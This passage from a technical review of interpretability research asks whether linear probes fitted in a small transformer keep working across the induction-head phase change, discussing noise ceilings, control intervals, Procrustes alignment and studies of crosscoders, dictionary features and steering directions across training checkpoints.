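where $n$ is the number of examples per class before splitting, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the length of the class difference in standard deviations of the noise. With a separation of 4 in 256 dimensions, the ceiling is 0.97 for 2,000 examples per class, 0.76 for 200 and only 0.24 for 20. A cosine of 0.3 between checkpoints would be good evidence of change in the first case and no evidence in the last.

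The later checkpoint may have noisier vectors, so each checkpoint needs its own ceiling. If the two directions come from separate texts and equally large samples, dividing the observed cosine by the geometric mean of the ceilings roughly corrects for the noise. For example, an observed cosine of 0.3 becomes about 0.40 when both ceilings are 0.76. Logistic-regression probes need a measured ceiling because the formula doesn't apply to them. Tsatsos found cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 between the fitted probes of base and distilled models, and 0.82 to 0.86 between their class differences. Tsatsos treats the probe cosines as a lower bound on agreement.

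Any few thousand steps of training may make a frozen probe less accurate, so a drop across the phase change may not be caused by the phase change. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model whose weights stayed fixed. Adding meaningless padding to the prompt changed the residual vectors and made probes transfer less well. The test therefore needs to compare the drop with the drop over a control interval of equal length outside the phase change, preferably one on each side, because early training tends to change a model faster.

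An ordinary one-layer model, which has no phase change, provides another control if it is trained on the same data with the same schedule. Let $G$ be the refitted probe's accuracy minus the frozen probe's at the end of an interval. The excess gap is

$$D = \left(G_2^{\text{window}} - G_2^{\text{control}}\right) - \left(G_1^{\text{window}} - G_1^{\text{control}}\right)$$

where the subscript is the number of layers. If the gaps are 20 and 8 points in the two-layer model and 9 and 7 in the one-layer model (invented numbers), then $D$ is 10 points. For the current token, that would suggest that the phase change did harm the probe. For the previous token it could simply mean that new information had appeared, so the frozen probe's own change in accuracy matters too.

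Depth could still explain part of the excess. A one-layer model with smeared keys would help test this, since it also goes through the phase change.

As a further control, Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How". Most rotated about as much as the safety direction, so its rotation wasn't unusual. The same comparison would show whether token directions rotate more than others during the phase change.

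All of this needs several training runs with different random seeds, because fitting ten probes to one model improves the estimate for that model but still provides only one observation of a phase change.

Even a probe that still works after the transition may detect information the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe identifies the previous token, and a text contains "Mrs D" and later "Mrs" again. To test whether the induction head uses what the probe detects, one can replace only the part of the vector at the first "D" that lies in the probe's subspace, using the corresponding part from a text where another word came before "D". If the head uses that information, its attention from the second "Mrs" to the first "D" should fall. Replacing random components of the same size should have much less effect. Before the transition, even the replacement in the probe's subspace should have little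 effect, because no later head matches tokens this way yet.

Aleksandrov and colleagues found that adding the average difference between two prompting methods did no better than adding a random vector in the settings they tested. Adding each example's own difference late in the network worked better, closing 83–92% of the gap between the model's output distributions.

### What Procrustes alignment can hide

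A frozen probe can fail on the raw vectors but work after Procrustes alignment whether the whole stream has rotated or only one property has moved. Suppose a property lies along the first axis of a three-dimensional stream, everything else lies along the third, and the second is empty. If training moves the property to the second axis, a quarter turn in the plane of the first two axes aligns the checkpoints exactly, although nothing else has moved. To tell these cases apart, one has to check how far the fitted rotation turns the directions of unrelated properties.

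The fit can also miss the property of interest, as it did with the verb forms in Pythia's readout. If the copied previous token accounts for 1% of the variance, an alignment that explains 99% could leave it out. Subtracting the mean from each set of vectors, the usual first step, also removes any shift shared by all the vectors in a set before the comparison.

After alignment, a probe can rank examples well even though its old threshold no longer works. Shire and Kim tested Procrustes alignment in 27 cases. The AUC stayed acceptable in all of them, but in 13 the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

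Information may still be present even if a probe does poorly after alignment. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. In tests on one such later checkpoint and two pairs of separately trained models, a rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, while a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the vectors, recovered nearly all of it.

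## What has been measured across checkpoints

Nobody seems to have published the direct experiment of fitting a linear probe in a small transformer just before the induction phase change and applying it unchanged just after, so the evidence is indirect. A lack of checkpoints can't explain why this experiment is missing, since Olsson and colleagues saved about 40 inside the phase-change window for each of their small models.

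Several studies have made related measurements. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot et al., 2023) refitted probes throughout the training of BERT models. Three papers fitted dictionaries of features to the residual stream: *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025), *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), and *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović et al., 2026). *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li et al., 2025) tested when adding a direction for an emotion to the stream starts to change what a model writes, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) did the same for character traits. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun et al., 2026) did apply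 probes fitted on earlier checkpoints to later ones, but only late in training.

| Study | Models | Property | Checkpoints | Frozen or refitted | Phase change inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | BERT, five seeds | Nine language tasks | Steps 0 to 2 million | Refitted | Not measured |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 6.9B | Dictionary features | 32, steps 0 to 143,000 | One dictionary for all, plus refitted probes | Yes |
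| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | Features used for verb agreement | Two or three at a time | One dictionary per set | Probably, in Pythia |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 410M | Dictionary features | Seven, steps 0 to 143,000 | Refitted, with some old directions reused | Yes |
| She and colleagues | CrystalCoder, Amber (7B) | Emotions, reasoning | Every 15,000 steps | Refitted | Probably not |
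| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, Apertus-8B | Four character traits | From 4.2 billion tokens (OLMo-3) | Refitted, then reused for steering | Probably not |
| Liu and colleagues | OLMo-3, Apertus-8B | Whether the model will answer correctly | From step 200,000 (OLMo-3-7B) | Both | No |
| Tsatsos | Four base models and their distilled versions | Safe or unsafe prompt | Finished models | Both | No |

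### Probe subspaces that keep turning

The official checkpoints of the BERT models start at step 20,000, when probes on many tasks already do nearly as well as they ever will. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore repeated the first 20,000 steps of training from the same starting weights and saved 29 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they refitted linear probes for tasks such as labelling parts of speech.

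A probe for a task with several classes has several weight vectors, which together span a subspace. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the angles between the subspaces are

$$\theta_k = \arccos \sigma_k\!\left(Q_A^\top Q_B\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the two subspaces share a direction.

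The probes improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when their subspaces rotated by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. Near the end of training, the subspaces rotated by only 5° to 20° between checkpoints, even though the late checkpoints are roughly 100 times as far apart as the early ones.

A single 45° turn of the subspace would reduce a frozen probe's accuracy only slightly, from 0.977 to 0.921 if the class means were 4 standard deviations apart and noise were equal in all directions. Four such turns, each in a new direction, would reduce the cosine with the original to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.69. If the subspace instead moved back and forth around a fixed position, the losses wouldn't add up. Testing a frozen probe at later checkpoints could distinguish these cases, which is impossible from the angles between neighbouring checkpoints alone.

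Some of the turning probably comes from the method. Each probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers. The weights shifted toward the lower layers between steps 100 and 1,000, then moved back up until about step 10,000. This shift can turn a subspace even if nothing rotates within any single layer. Noise in fitting the probes also widens the angles, most likely early in training, when the information is weakest.

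Models with different random seeds encode the same property in subspaces more than 80° apart, although their probes perform about equally well. The subspaces are about 60° apart in two models with the same starting weights but slightly different training text. Much of a probe's direction evidently depends on the starting weights.

Part-of-speech labelling had nearly stopped improving by step 10,000, but its subspace kept rotating. A refitted probe's accuracy can therefore hold steady while the underlying direction changes. It is unclear whether any of this involves induction heads, because BERT can use words on both sides of a masked word and nobody checked these models for an induction circuit.

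### One feature with a direction per checkpoint

To follow features while they turn, Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders. Like the dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to the readout, a crosscoder covers several checkpoints at once, but it rebuilds residual vectors instead of readout rows. Let $a^{(t)}(x)$ be the residual vector for the same token $x$ at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder computes

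$$f(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\, a^{(t)}(x) + b\right), \qquad \hat a^{(t)}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} f(x) + b^{(t)}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero, and each feature's direction at checkpoint $t$ is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$. Training penalises the dictionary for using many features, so a feature's column shrinks toward zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful.

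Suppose a two-dimensional stream encodes "plural noun" along $(1, 0)$ at one checkpoint and along $(0, 1)$ at the next. A crosscoder can store this as a single feature with one direction per checkpoint. If each checkpoint had its own dictionary, a researcher would have to match the two perpendicular directions by noticing that both respond to the same words. He and colleagues point out that this kind of matching is error-prone because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

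A crosscoder doesn't replace a frozen probe, though, because the sum in the first formula runs over all checkpoints, so the activation used to rebuild an early vector depends partly on late ones. Ge and colleagues trained a new linear probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint alone, whether a feature was active. The probe's error was lower where the feature's column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87, so the column's length is a fair guide to whether the information is linearly decodable at that checkpoint.

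### The turn at step 1,000

In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features. Some exist in the untrained network, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others start to form at around step 1,000. The directions of this later group after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to their directions before it. They then rotate slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resemble the directions from just after step 1,000.

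In Pythia models, step 1,000 is about 2.1 billion tokens into training, around when induction heads emerge. At first sight, this is strong evidence that a frozen probe would fail across the phase change.

But the perpendicular directions belong to features that hardly existed before the turn. The crosscoder keeps a short column for a feature even at checkpoints where it is inactive, and it initialises the columns identically for all checkpoints. The "old direction" of such a feature may therefore be little more than a remnant of the crosscoder's initialisation. Features present when the model was initialised would be a better test, because a probe for the current token also detects something the model has encoded from the beginning. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M were present at initialisation, and it would be useful to measure their angles across step 1,000.

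The comparison also uses raw directions, so a rotation of the whole residual stream would look the same as thousands of directions turning separately. The readout reorganises at about the same time, so it is hard to attribute the turning to induction heads.

There is some evidence that new features crowd the old ones. Ge and colleagues gave each feature a share of the available dimensions,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

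where $w_i$ is its column and $\hat w_i$ the same column scaled to length 1. A feature that is perpendicular to all others gets 1, and two equally long features along the same direction get 1/2 each. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point. They suggest that the initial features become compressed to make room for new ones. If so, a frozen probe could face more interference even where its own direction stays put.

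In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but features that mark a repeated pair appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after induction heads form. The test for an induction feature was strict. The feature had to respond to the second occurrence of a pair such as "Mrs D" but not to the first, in at least 20 instances among its strongest examples. The heads may operate for a long time before the middle layer has features that pass such a test, so a probe for repetition could keep changing well after the phase change.

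### Features that outlast the interval

Bayazit and colleagues studied how features contribute to one task, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rises from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. One of their crosscoders covers checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Xu found that the strongest induction head in this model formed between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. The interval between the crosscoder's first two checkpoints therefore probably contains at least the start of the phase change.

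For each feature they estimated the effect of deleting it on the preference for the right verb, then divided by the total over the three checkpoints:

$$r_i^{(t)} = \frac{\lvert E_i^{(t)}\rvert}{\sum_{t'} \lvert E_i^{(t')}\rvert}$$

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
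| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word pieces matter early in training and then fade, while features for grammatical groups start to matter later. Some of the early features keep much of their effect across the first interval. The feature for "woman" loses most of its effect by 4 billion tokens and later regains some of it.

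These numbers measure effects on the output, not directions in activation space, so the persistence of the "ans" feature is only weak evidence that a frozen probe for it would keep working. It does suggest that the model kept its token-level features when it acquired new ones.

### Putting old directions into the finished model

The closest measurement to a frozen probe across the phase change is by Stecher and colleagues. They trained a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and matched features by when they were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model were stable over at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation.

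At step 1,000, these features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were close to random relative to their final directions.

Each dictionary feature has an encoder row that detects it and a decoder column that writes it back into the residual stream. The researchers took the final dictionary, replaced either the encoder rows or the decoder columns with their versions from step 1,000, and ran the final model on the reconstructed vectors.

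| Change to the stable features | Added loss, 160M | Added loss, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Use the old decoder columns | 0.96 nats | 0.61 nats |
| Use the old encoder rows | 0.58 nats | 0.44 nats |

Writing a feature along its old direction increased the loss about as much as leaving the feature out. The bottom row is more relevant to probes because it tests encoder rows, which are linear detectors, fitted at step 1,000 and applied unchanged at step 143,000. Using these old detectors added less loss than removing the feature, but still 64% as much in the smaller model and 85% as much in the larger one.

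These percentages are not probe accuracies, because a detector that fires on the wrong tokens can do more damage than one that never fires. The interval also runs from the start of the phase change to the end of training, so the phase change is a very small part of it. Some of the mismatch may come from training separate dictionaries, because of the seed problem already mentioned.

In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the increase in loss from removing the stable features came from the 19 that were hardest to interpret. Many of these were active on garbled characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing the other 32 raised the loss by about 0.001 nats. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about ordinary tokens or grammar.

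Dahiya and Blondin's transplant seems to suggest the opposite, since a head's final weights worked fairly well at step 2,000. The results are compatible if most of the rotation is over by then. Ge and colleagues also found a sharp turn around step 1,000 and slow rotation afterwards. This explanation is a guess based on three different measurements of different features, but it predicts that a probe fitted at step 2,000 should keep working for much longer than one fitted at step 1,000.

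### Directions that still steer

In steering experiments, researchers add a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and check whether the text changes. She et al. did this with emotions. To find a direction for anger, they gave the model pairs of short scenarios, one angry and one not, took the difference between the two residual vectors for each pair, and used the first principal component of these differences. In CrystalCoder, adding this direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already write angrily in response to prompts well before that point.

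Near the onset, the cosine between directions from neighbouring checkpoints suddenly dropped. The drop is poor evidence of rotation, though it could reflect a real change in how the model encodes anger. If two directions have nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can make the first principal component jump from one to the other. The paper also describes the early directions as mostly noise, and each checkpoint went through its own short round of fine-tuning before the measurement. The drop comes far too late to be related to the formation of the first induction heads.

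Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions much earlier, the first at 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of training. They had OLMo-3-7B continue stories about a character named Alex, described as cruel in some prompts and kind in others. After a judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character, they took the difference between the average residual vectors for the cruel and kind versions as a direction for "evil". They used the same method for sycophancy, rudeness and humour, although a usable humour direction took much longer to appear. The method didn't work on the earliest checkpoints because the text they generated was too poor.

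These first directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. They still steered the final model and its instruction-trained versions, though usually less strongly than later directions did. In control tests at five checkpoints, random directions and directions from shuffled labels had little effect.

How can a direction work at a cosine of 0.3? To steer, the researchers added

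$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the residual vectors in the model being steered. With $c = 0.5$, the old direction pushes the stream by $0.15\mu$ along the final one, which may be enough. The rest of the push goes in perpendicular directions, and some of these may also carry the trait. At the end of training, directions for "evil" from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosines below 0.5 with each other, yet each one steered text in the other formats. Apparently the trait has no single direction. The change during training is still real, because the early and late directions came from the same kind of prompt, and swapping the judge model alone left cosines of at least 0.93.

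Steering with a direction from an earlier checkpoint shows that later layers respond to a push along it. A frozen probe has to separate texts along that direction despite everything else that varies there, so it could fail where steering succeeds. Steering with old directions can also fail. In Apertus-8B, for example, directions for "evil" from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model.

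### Does 0.22% come before or after induction heads?

Induction heads in OLMo-3 probably form before 13 billion tokens of training, but there is no direct measurement. The model processes about 4.2 million tokens per training step, which is 512 sequences if each has 8,192 tokens. For that setup, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form at about 0.9 billion tokens. The formula gave less than half the observed value for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had equally long sequences, but even with an error that large, the heads would still form well before 13 billion tokens.

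This estimate is less certain because Xu first found three strong induction heads in OLMo 1B at the 23-billion-token checkpoint. That analysis covered at most ten checkpoints across training, so the heads could have formed much earlier. Computing prefix-matching scores at OLMo-3's early public checkpoints, which come about every 4 billion tokens, would settle the question for that model. If the estimate is right, induction heads will already be present at the first of these checkpoints.

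The early persona directions are therefore most likely evidence about what happens after the phase change. They show that a direction can rotate far over the remaining 99.8% of training and still have the same effect.

### Frozen probes late in training

Liu and colleagues trained probes to predict, without running a full test, whether a model in training would answer a given question correctly. They applied probes trained at one checkpoint unchanged to later ones, where these did only slightly worse than more recently trained probes. On the last checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, a probe from step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for a probe from step 1.4 million. On the last checkpoint of Apertus-8B, an early probe had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for a refitted one.

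Step 200,000 of OLMo-3 is about 840 billion tokens into training, so every checkpoint in this comparison formed induction heads long before it was probed. The probes were small transformers that read every layer. Linear probes in the same study averaged only 0.58, even at their own checkpoint. A probe that reads only the residual vectors can also do fairly well by learning which questions are hard, since hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training.

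The type of probe made a large difference. A probe that adjusted the model's own weights fell from 0.67 at step 200,000 to 0.57 at the end. When the researchers damaged a checkpoint by adding noise to its weights, the better probe still ranked questions nearly as well as before, but it predicted an average score of 46% when the true average had fallen to 29%. Shire and Kim's harmful-prompt probes similarly preserved the ranking but not the scale.

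Tsatsos's result on distillation is closer in one respect, because it uses linear probes, which still worked after a moderate rotation. But distillation starts from a finished model whose heads already write to and read from established directions. Further training is likely to leave most of those directions unchanged, since moving one would break any component that reads from it.

Before the phase change, much less depends on the old directions. No induction head yet reads the output of the head that will become the previous-token head, so training can change the direction of that output with little effect on the loss. Once the induction circuit works, the same change would raise the loss. Frozen probes should therefore stay accurate for longer after the phase change than across it, and late successes like these don't show how well a probe trained just before the phase change would work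 afterward.
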